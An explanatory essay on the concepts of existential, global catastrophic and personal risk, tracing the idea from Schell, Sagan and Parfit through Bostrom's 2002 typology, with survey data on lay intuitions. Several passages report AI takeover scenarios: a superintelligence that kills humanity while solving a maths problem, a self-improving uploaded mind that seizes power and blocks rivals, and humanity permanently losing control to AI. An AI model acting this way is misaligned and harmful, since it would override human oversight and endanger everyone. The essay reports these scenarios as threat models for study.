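# Existential risk, global catastrophic risk and personal risk: how the categories differ and why "x-risk" spread

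## What personal, global catastrophic and existential risk mean

An existential risk, or "x-risk", is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in *Existential Risks* (2002). Researchers who study very large disasters usually discuss it alongside global catastrophic risk, which threatens serious damage to human well-being across the world, and personal risk, which threatens one individual. Much of the confusion around "x-risk" arises because the term strictly covers only the most severe of the three categories, but many people use it much more broadly.

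### Risk, scope and severity

A risk is a possible harm. The usual way to measure one is to multiply its probability by its magnitude, as the risk researcher Seth Baum (2009) puts it in his review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives is as serious as the certain loss of a thousand.

Probability here means the confidence that a reasonable person should have, given the evidence available now. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for somebody who cannot tell, even if it later turns out to be empty. For rare and extreme disasters, the risk calculation may itself be wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a physicist puts the chance of an experiment destroying the Earth at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand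 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

Magnitude has two parts. Scope is how many people and generations a harm reaches, and severity is how badly it affects each person it reaches. Bostrom's 2002 paper arranged risks in a grid by these two measures, with severity called "intensity". In his 2013 version, scope runs from one person, through a region and the whole world, to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable, through endurable, to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life.

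A risk's category depends on its scope and severity, not its probability. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, the Cambridge researcher Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century. Such an impact is an existential risk, though a very small one, because nobody can rule out that it would end the species. The term "existential risk" describes how much humanity could lose, so anyone who uses it should also estimate how likely that loss is.

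### The three categories

**Personal risk** is a risk of harm to one individual, from a stolen car to death. In 2002, Bostrom put a lifetime prison sentence and permanent severe brain injury in the same class as death, because each irreversibly cuts a person off from the sort of life they aspire to. He defined existential risk on the same pattern, with humanity in place of the individual.

A **global catastrophic risk** is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The wording goes back to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. The editors acknowledged using the term loosely. Catastrophes on this scale have already happened, and the Oxford Martin School's description of the book cites wars and plagues as examples.

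An **existential risk** is one that threatens humanity with extinction or with what Bostrom calls the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Potential here means, roughly, the range of good futures still open to humanity and its successors.

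**Extinction risk**, the risk that no humans survive, is one kind of existential risk.

### One pathogen, four outcomes

Take a single hazard, a virus that a laboratory has engineered to be deadlier than anything in nature, and suppose that it gets out.

In the mildest case, the pathogen infects one technician, who dies without passing it on. The threat to the technician is a personal risk. It ranks low in the typology because it affects only one person, though its severity for that person is the highest possible.

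If the disease spreads across several continents and kills 20 million people, roughly one person in 400, before doctors contain it, it is a global catastrophe on the most common reading. Some authors reserve the label for the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic is a precedent. It killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, and civilisation survived.

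In a third version, so many people fall ill that food, water, power and policing fail (biosecurity researchers call this a "wildfire" pandemic), governments dissolve, and perhaps most of the world's population dies. Over the following centuries, the survivors rebuild. This is enormously worse than 20 million deaths, but it is still a global catastrophe and not an existential one, because humanity recovers. Under the definition in *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to count as existential.

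Under the second condition, the right category can depend on what happens centuries after the last victim dies. The same virus could kill the same number of people but leave the survivors at subsistence level, with advanced technology never returning. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists an outcome of this kind among the cases that a good definition has to include, though it isn't extinction. People living through the collapse couldn't be certain which kind of catastrophe they were in.

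In the last version nobody survives, so this is extinction and therefore an existential catastrophe. There are no later generations, so the harm extends to the whole human future. Killing everyone is also much harder for a virus than killing most people, because humans live in many environments and the disease would have to leave any remaining groups unable to sustain themselves or to reproduce. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: a harm begins, it grows to global scale, and it reaches everyone. The harm can be stopped at each stage. In the technician's case the virus never gets past the first stage, and in the two middle cases it reaches global scale but not everyone.

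### Existential catastrophe without extinction

An existential catastrophe doesn't require a high death toll. A permanent global tyranny would be one even if it killed few people, because humanity would lose its chance of a better future.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a scenario in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the whole Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and everybody dies. If "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, the catastrophe would be the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came much earlier, when the regime closed off every route of escape, and they want a definition that counts the takeover as the catastrophe, even if it killed very few people.

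Ord later sorted existential catastrophes by what they make effectively permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world that keeps its civilisation "but locked into a terrible form". The last kind counts as existential almost entirely because it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable global risk, though he called it extremely horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would fall into the existential category if it never ended, even if it treated people no differently from day to day.

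Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the corresponding point about artificial intelligence. A large and healthy population could permanently lose any say over its own future, while the survivors of a catastrophe that killed an extraordinary number of people could still be able to rebuild. A death count would rank the second outcome as worse, even though the first is the existential one.

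"Existential" can reasonably be called a strange word for a situation in which everyone goes on existing, and Greaves has some sympathy with this objection. She keeps the word for continuity with earlier discussion, and suggests that what fails to exist in such cases is, perhaps, a flourishing future. That connects the word to existence, but a newcomer will probably still think it means extinction.

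Conversely, not every extinction would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, but no one is worried about an ending after the longest future that physics allows. Careful definitions therefore specify *premature* extinction. Our descendants might also evolve into a different species, which need not be a disaster, so Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species. These refinements rarely matter for threats in the next century or two.

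An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen. The engineered virus may pose an existential risk while it sits in a freezer, even though no catastrophe has occurred. If the laboratory destroys its stock, the risk from that stock disappears without the catastrophe ever happening.

People who work on the subject sometimes confuse an existential risk with an existential catastrophe. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes a paper on biological threats in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assume that certain pandemics each have a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because any global pandemic already carries some chance of extinction. They presumably meant a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

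### Strict and loose uses of "x-risk"

Very few catastrophes would count as existential in the strict sense. Ord excludes even new dark ages, "terrible though they would be", because humanity might recover from them. In practice, people's use of the term departs from this strict sense in two directions.

Some people use "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean the risk of extinction alone. Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion up to then had dealt only with extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh defines existential risk and extinction risk separately, but warns that he may use the terms interchangeably because his review covers just extinction. That's reasonable, but it can make numbers look more comparable than they are. For engineered pathogens, he contrasts Millett and Snyder-Beattie's judgement that full extinction is extremely unlikely with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century.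 Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from estimating different things.

Many more people use the term too broadly. The Convergence Analysis post criticizes people who apply "existential risk" to events that fall well short of destroying most of humanity's potential, or who treat it as a synonym for global catastrophic risk. Sienicki and Sienicki find the same problem in public debate about AI, where mass death, the collapse of states, biological extinction and a permanent loss of human control are often grouped together. Even specialists' explanations can encourage this. In *Existential risk*, an entry on a website for AI safety researchers, Bloom, Pace and colleagues explain an x-risk as one with "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity". Their examples,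 extinction and permanent global totalitarianism, fit the strict definition, but a reader who remembered only the explanation could count almost any huge disaster as an x-risk.

People who agree on the facts about nuclear war can still disagree about whether it is an x-risk, because the term has a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, it is hard to dispute that nuclear war is one. A study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, although other modellers expect much milder effects on the climate. In the strict sense, it depends on whether anyone would survive and, if so, whether they could recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what is meant, because everyone understands it and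 "existential risk" is jargon.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the strict sense of existential risk, objecting that Bostrom's scheme demotes genocide and world war to a lesser category because they do not destroy humanity as a whole. Bostrom did say that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor, and that genocide is terminal for the people it destroys. This is a decent reply to a charge of indifference, but his scheme still ranks the loss of humanity's future above any harm that humanity survives.

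Three questions follow. The first is where to draw the lines: how many deaths make a catastrophe global, how much potential must be lost before the loss is existential, and what to call a tyranny that leaves a slight chance of escape. The second is why philosophers' jargon spread so widely when the plainer "extinction risk" was available. The third is whether lost potential deserves a priority of its own, beyond the harm to people alive when disaster strikes. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, partly because they disagree about whether it is a loss when future people never exist. Someone who sees no loss there can still dread a virus that kills everyone. To that person, extinction is worse than a collapse with few survivors because those few die too. Bostrom and Ord would also count the loss of every generation that would have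 followed.

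## 1945–2001: Extinction is argued to be a separate kind of loss

Nuclear weapons led people to ask what human extinction would destroy besides the lives of those killed. The astronomer Carl Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) quotes several early warnings of this danger from physicists. Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, wrote in 1947 that a war fought with greatly improved atomic weapons might endanger human survival. In 1949 a government advisory committee under J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb because it thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage.

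These warnings don't cover how much worse extinction would be than a war that killed almost everybody. In the 1980s several writers argued that the death toll leaves out most of what would be lost in extinction. If a war kills 4.95 billion people out of 5 billion, killing the rest raises the toll by only about 1 per cent.

### Schell's "second death"

The American writer Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, first had to show that a nuclear war could end the human species. He relied heavily on a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences about the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The Academy estimated that ten thousand megatons of explosions would destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent over the Southern. At the upper end of these estimates, ten minutes outdoors could leave an unprotected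 person with incapacitating sunburn, and the light might blind the insects that pollinate plants. The world's arsenals held about twenty thousand megatons. Schell thought that nobody understood the Earth well enough to rule out extinction, though he didn't claim that it was certain or even likely.

To show what would be lost, Schell compared two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills most people but leaves a few million survivors, who might one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but the species ends once the existing population has died off. Schell concluded that the deaths of individuals and the death of the species are separate losses. A nuclear extinction would cause both at once, and he worried that people would be too overwhelmed by the billions of deaths to notice the loss of the species, which he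 called the "second death". The example separates the two losses but doesn't show which is bigger, so someone could accept it and still think the war much worse than the sterilisation.

The most obvious part of the second loss is that future generations never get to live. Schell admitted that it is hard to say who the victim of this would be, because the unborn aren't yet persons, so he also looked for a loss to people who already exist. Borrowing from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, he described a "common world" of cities, institutions, art and science, which people enter at birth and leave behind at death, and which needs new people to take it over. Much of what people do now makes sense only as part of something that others will continue, so the risk of extinction threatens the meaning of that work while they are still doing it.

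Schell's most radical claim is that humanity is the source of all the worth we know of. Things can be useful, just or beautiful only to somebody, so it makes no sense to weigh the whole species against any one ideal. Schell used this argument against the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1958 that humanity may stake all life for the sake of a life worth living, meaning a free one. Schell replied that an individual can die for others, but humanity has nobody to die for because it already includes all the others. In practice, one or two governments would be risking everybody else's lives and descendants, which is aggression rather than self-sacrifice.

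This reply to Jaspers is strong but has an awkward consequence, which Schell accepted. If every standard of value presupposes humanity, we can't say in any simple sense that the end of humanity would be bad.

His advice about risk is harder to defend. He compared the stake to infinity, and since a fraction of infinity is still infinity, he thought we should treat a possible extinction as though it were certain, although he didn't think this justified committing crimes to prevent it. This is understandable as a warning against complacency, but choosing between policies requires a finite stake, however large. If the stake is infinite, a one in ten chance of losing it is no worse than a one in a billion chance, and a treaty that halved the risk would achieve nothing.

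### Sagan's 500 trillion

A year later, Sagan gave a finite estimate of what was at stake. His article presented new research on what became known as nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from burning cities and forests block sunlight and cool the Earth's surface. He put the threshold for this effect very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads. Forty biologists who reviewed the findings couldn't rule out human extinction.

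Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war. Some people argued that going from there to the death of everyone was only one more order of magnitude, a factor of about ten. Sagan thought the difference was far greater, because their comparison ignored all the people who would never live. He estimated how many there would be from three inputs:

- The population stays constant. He doesn't print a figure, but his result implies about 5 billion.
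- The average lifetime is around 100 years.
- Humanity lasts about ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species.

Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years, which at 5 billion people per lifetime comes to 500 trillion people. On this measure, Sagan wrote, the stakes are a million times greater for extinction than for a war that kills hundreds of millions.

The estimate is rough, and its size comes almost entirely from the assumption that humanity would otherwise last ten million years. If it would last only another 10,000 years, the total falls to 500 billion, still a hundred times the number of people then alive. The comparison with war deaths is more doubtful, because the million-to-one ratio treats a person who never exists as equal to a person who is killed, and Sagan gave no argument for this. He also mentioned other ways to measure the loss, including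 culture, science, and what our ancestors did for their descendants. Bostrom later made the same kind of calculation with much larger futures.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the question its best-known form. At the end of the book, as the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* entry recounts, he compares a world at peace with two possible nuclear wars, one that wipes out 99 per cent of humanity and one that leaves no survivors.

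Everyone agrees that near-extinction is worse than peace and that extinction is worse still. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and near-extinction or the one between near-extinction and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was much greater. He pointed out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so its history so far may be a tiny part of the whole.

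Counting only deaths, the step from peace to the death of 99 per cent of people is 99 times as large as the last step, from there to extinction. The last step can be larger only if the lost future matters more than the deaths of 98 per cent of the people now alive. That takes fewer future lives than Sagan's enormous number suggests. If the population is 5 billion and each lost future life counts as much as a present death, one more generation is about enough. If a lost future life counts for a thousandth of a present death, the lost future would have to be roughly 100,000 years long.

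There is also an assumption that's easy to miss, which is that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. Let *D* be the badness of killing everyone now alive, *V* the value of humanity's future, and *r* the chance that the survivors rebuild and go on to have that future. The expected sizes of the two steps are then:

- from peace to near-extinction: 0.99*D* + (1 − *r*)*V*
- from near-extinction to extinction: 0.01*D* + *rV*

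The last step is larger only if (2*r* − 1)*V* is greater than 0.98*D*. If the future is valuable, *r* must be more than a half. If the survivors will probably not recover, most of the future's expected value is already lost in the step from peace. A more valuable future then makes that step larger still, so somebody who shares all of Parfit's values but expects civilisation never to return should disagree with his answer.

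### What the argument needs

Even if recovery is likely, Parfit's answer depends on humanity otherwise having a long future. If humanity would die out soon anyway, extinction would eliminate only the last survivors and the few generations after them, and most of what makes it especially bad would be gone.

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at around 30 per cent. He looked beyond nuclear war to threats such as engineered diseases and physics experiments that go wrong. He also defended the "doomsday argument", which starts from our place in the order of human births. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If the eventual total is Sagan's 500 trillion, we are among the first 0.02 per cent, which would be very unlikely for somebody picked at random. If humanity ends soon, our position is not unusual. Leslie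 concluded that we should think an early end more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests. Many philosophers reject this reasoning, partly because nobody picked us at random from all the humans who will ever live. If the argument works, it both strengthens and weakens Parfit's case, because it makes extinction more probable but shrinks the future we can expect to lose.

The argument also depends on the future being worth having, but Sagan counted future lives without considering their quality. If those lives would on average be neither good nor bad, losing 500 trillion of them does not make the last step any worse. If they would mostly be miserable, preventing them is a reason in favour of extinction, and the last step could be an improvement despite the deaths. Leslie took this reasoning seriously enough to list philosophical theories among the dangers to humanity, including the theory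 that ethics is mainly about reducing suffering.

The most disputed premise is that there is value in lives that haven't begun. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and people who never exist can't be worse off. Parfit (2017) pointed out that principles of this kind imply we could all choose to have no children, and so end human history, without doing anything wrong. He believed these principles were deeply mistaken, given what our successors might achieve over the next million or billion years. But he didn't think they were obviously mistaken, because one can reasonably doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for nobody.

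Many people's intuitions about having children make the problem worse. A note in *Reasons and Persons* describes an alleged asymmetry: it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be wretched, but there is no moral reason to have a child who would be happy. If the same applies to the whole future, the happiness of future people gives us no reason to preserve it, while their misery gives us a reason not to.

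Without this premise, the last step in Parfit's comparison adds only the final 1 per cent of deaths and whatever else extinction does to people already alive. One such effect is the loss of what Schell calls the common world. *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, a later Lit Hub essay, also starts from the living. It finds something "cold and impersonal" in adding up the well-being of people who would never exist, and looks to our own values and practices instead. These are real reasons to regret extinction, and they don't depend on any view about the unborn. But it's hard to see how they could make extinction a million times worse than a great war, because they concern what a limited number of living people care about.

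The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, used this premise to argue against the American policy of nuclear deterrence. He thought the Cold War question of whether it was better to be "red or dead" was too narrow because it left out future generations. He held that it matters considerably more that future generations exist than that they live free of Soviet domination. The worse nuclear war is compared with Soviet domination, the larger the added risk of domination we should accept to make war less likely. McMahan concluded that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on non-nuclear defence than to continue with deterrence, although some third policy might be better than either. His argument also depends on several claims about probabilities that his opponents would have denied. And it depends on Soviet domination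 being much less bad than extinction, which is plausible for a regime that eventually falls but less plausible for a tyranny that could never end.

### How people answer Parfit's question

Parfit's guess about other people's answers was largely right. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put an adapted version of his question to members of the public in Britain and the United States and to students at Oxford. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the cause of the disaster. They also lowered the share of people killed in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable.

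Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version was about zebras instead of humans, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, much as in Schell's example. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, they told participants that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way, without war, crime or sadness.

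| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The sample sizes cover all versions together.*

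Fewer than one in four members of the public gave Parfit's answer to the basic question, but about seven in ten gave it when told that the future would be wonderful. These figures leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the students who got the basic question. If we count every British participant, the share still rises from 19 per cent on the basic question to 67 per cent on the utopia version, so the exclusions don't explain the result.

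Schubert and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low figures on the basic question: people feel strongly for the victims, and they neglect the long-term consequences. The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. In the sterilisation version, which involves no killing, the British figure rose much higher, but the American increase wasn't statistically significant. The zebra version had a clear effect in both countries, though people may be more used to thinking about animals as species than as individuals.

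The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. It described a good and very long future, guaranteed that humanity would recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe, and stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The basic question doesn't mention recovery. Some people who chose the step from peace may have doubted that civilisation could survive losing four-fifths of humanity, which would make their answer reasonable even on Parfit's values. The long-term reminder also raises the possibility of recovery, so the experiment can't show whether participants forgot about the future or were pessimistic about it.

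The researchers also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, most of whom were probably familiar with these arguments. On the basic question, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. This confirms that the question captures something that matters to people who work on reducing existential risk or support that work. It doesn't show whether they took up the cause because they already held this belief or came to the belief through the cause.

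The American and student samples were attempts to replicate the British results, and the main pattern held in both. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also found that most participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. The share was 66 to 70 per cent across two American samples and one Chinese sample, compared with 78 per cent of an American sample of 183 in the 2019 study. The newer study didn't repeat Parfit's comparison, so it can't be used to judge whether people still think the step from peace is greater. Its results do complicate the idea that people think only of the victims, because the reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who die.

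Even so, when Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, teaching participants to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change how they weighed preventing extinction against such issues. People can evidently care about future generations without reaching Parfit's conclusion about how much those generations matter.

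Schubert (2018) points out in a conference talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk*, that Parfit made a psychological prediction as well as a moral claim. The surveys test only the prediction and don't settle the moral question. Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, so finding that they do is no new evidence that he was wrong.

The experiments are more useful for explaining why people disagree. If somebody changes their answer as soon as they think about the future, their first answer probably wasn't a considered rejection of Parfit's view. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection might lead more people to agree with him, and note that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, and people who are good at such tests can still be wrong about ethics. The researchers also reminded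 participants of the long future, but didn't ask any of them to consider that, after extinction, there would be no one to miss it. That prompt might have changed some of their answers back.

A survey can't supply the premises either. The researchers told participants in the utopia version to assume a wonderful future. When asked for their own view, the 183 Americans expected a future about as good as the present, with an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale. They were also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which is close to the premise that person-affecting views deny. Their average was again about 4.5, barely above the midpoint.

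## 2002: Bostrom defines existential risk

Schell, Sagan and Parfit wrote about extinction, mostly through nuclear war. Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped some twenty scenarios under a single heading, from engineered viruses to a world government that permanently halts technological progress. It grouped them by their effect on humanity's prospects, and several need not involve anyone dying early. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential risk studies as a unified field from this paper and call its definition perhaps the most canonical to date. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki still used wording very close to Bostrom's, defining existential AI risk by outcomes that "permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential".

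### The six boxes

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they reach and how badly they affect each person:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| **Local** | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal risk kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so Bostrom counted a life sentence in prison as a terminal outcome, along with death.

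Bostrom's examples of a terminal risk to a whole people are genocide and permanent enslavement. The box marked X covers the same kind of risk to all of humanity, which could die out or survive but permanently lose the future it might have had.

The analogy is imperfect because a prisoner can tell you what they have lost, while humanity has no single set of aspirations, and people born into a stunted world might not miss anything. One of Bostrom's examples of an existential disaster is the society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where most of the citizens are content. To call that society a catastrophe, somebody has to judge it by a standard that its citizens may not hold.

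The same event can also fall into different categories for different groups. According to Bostrom, a ten-year Nazi-style Reich is endurable only for humanity as a whole, which could recover, and could be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted. The category also depends on the amount of damage. Bostrom's example of an endurable global risk is ozone thinning, although Schell had based much of his case for possible extinction on ozone loss after a nuclear war.

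### Annihilation or lost potential

The paper defines an existential risk as the risk of something that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The first half covers any species our descendants might become, not only *Homo sapiens*. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) interprets the similar wording in Bostrom's 2013 paper as covering all sentient beings, and uses "humanity" instead. That interpretation is probably too broad, since many animals may be sentient but not intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

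The wording causes more trouble with intelligent machines. In one of Bostrom's extinction scenarios, people ask a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing them in the process. But the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a literal reading Earth-originating intelligent life has survived. The scenario still counts as an existential disaster under the other half of the definition, provided that a solar system full of calculation is worth very little compared with what humanity could have made of it.

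The other half of the definition requires a loss of potential to be both permanent and drastic. A global dark age doesn't qualify if it eventually passes, and neither does a small loss that lasts forever. The paper gives no figure for how much loss is drastic.

When Bostrom wrote about humanity's potential, he mostly meant its potential to become "posthuman", a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical capacities. If technical obstacles prevented humanity from ever getting there, he would count this as an existential disaster, which he called "technological arrest". That would include a peaceful and prosperous world that stayed roughly as it is now.

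*Endgame Philosophy* attacks this as the claim that merely remaining human is a kind of existential failure. That is a fair description of the 2002 paper, and many readers would reject the paper's view of what humanity is for. Beard and Torres trace that view to transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and to a form of utilitarianism that aims for the largest possible total of well-being. But the definition doesn't mention posthumanity, so somebody with other hopes for the future can accept it and disagree about which outcomes it covers.

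### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, with names that come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men".

A *bang* is a relatively sudden extinction, caused by accident or malice. In one scenario, somebody releases self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which eat the biosphere. Bostrom tentatively ranked this scenario as the most probable bang, with nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

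In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. For example, if civilisation collapsed, the survivors might never rebuild an industrial economy, because earlier generations would have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easy to reach. Bostrom notes that good records of our technology could make rebuilding easier.

A *shriek* is a future that becomes posthuman, but only in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form. In one example, scientists copy a human mind onto a computer, where it is much easier to improve. The copy makes itself smarter, uses that intelligence to find further improvements, and soon has far more power than anyone else. It then stops others from doing the same, so the future reflects one individual's preferences.

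A *whimper* happens gradually, as a posthuman civilisation loses the things we value. Bostrom's main example is evolution among digital minds, which could copy and modify themselves very quickly. Some spend part of their resources on play or other things we value that bring no competitive advantage. Others spend everything on growth, and over time they crowd out the rest. The winners might not be conscious. One society couldn't prevent this by taxing the second group, because societies without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom thought preventing it might require a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.

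Sorting outcomes into these classes requires value judgements as well as predictions. Bostrom notes that if a desirable future had to include as many as possible of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world would be a shriek if it took eighty years, because nearly all of them would die first. He leaves open whether a desirable future must include them. His definition of a bang also assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing, and he says that a collective suicide would be no disaster if that assumption were false.

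Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this his subjective opinion and didn't calculate it. His figure has no deadline and includes futures in which everybody survives, unlike Leslie's estimate of about 30 per cent, which covered only extinction within five centuries.

### Could the first atomic bomb have ignited the air?

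According to Bostrom, the first existential risk humans created was the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. Some physicists had feared it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because he judges risk by the best estimate available at the time.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview about the episode with Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In 1942, Teller asked a small group of physicists whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe then did the calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Inside Science's *The Fear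 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the reason from a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists: the heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions supplied.

By the day of the test, Bethe was certain that the atmosphere was safe. His only worry was that a part he had helped to design might not work. According to Bethe, Compton hadn't seen the calculations and remained uneasy. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at no more than a few in a million, but Bethe said she had completely misunderstood him.

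Two senior people on the same project seem to have held different probabilities. Bostrom's standard is the *best* current estimate, which presumably means Bethe's, so his example fits 1942, before anybody had checked, better than it fits the day of the explosion. Bethe may have been too certain, since the calculation could have contained a mistake. The 1946 report called for further work because its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. On this view, some risk remained in July 1945, though probably a very small one.

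A probability like this is hard to measure. Economists sometimes infer people's beliefs from the odds at which they will bet, but Bostrom points out that it makes no sense to bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings. The physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered his colleagues such a bet before the Trinity test.

Bostrom doesn't apply his own rule consistently. He counts all-out nuclear war as an existential risk as long as we can't be sure that humanity would survive it. But he says flatly that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is *not* an existential risk, because it wouldn't permanently destroy humanity's potential. By the rule he applied to the larger war, he would have to be sure of that. He probably thought the chance was too small to matter, which is reasonable, but then his classification depends on a minimum probability that isn't in his definition.

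### Why a separate category?

Bostrom treats existential risks separately mainly because we can't manage them by trial and error. Societies learned about epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by suffering them repeatedly. Nobody is left to learn from an extinction, and people under a permanent tyranny may understand the mistake but have no way to correct it. We therefore have to foresee existential dangers and pay to prevent them before we have seen the harm they do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument for preventing AI risks.

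This holds for the final disaster, but often not for the events that lead up to it. Bostrom himself notes that smaller meteor impacts help us estimate the chance of a species-destroying one. *Endgame Philosophy* questions his assumption that we get only one chance, because it relies on an AI or a doomsday weapon becoming fully functional almost overnight. If a dangerous technology develops in stages, people may learn a good deal from its early accidents, though how much depends on the technology.

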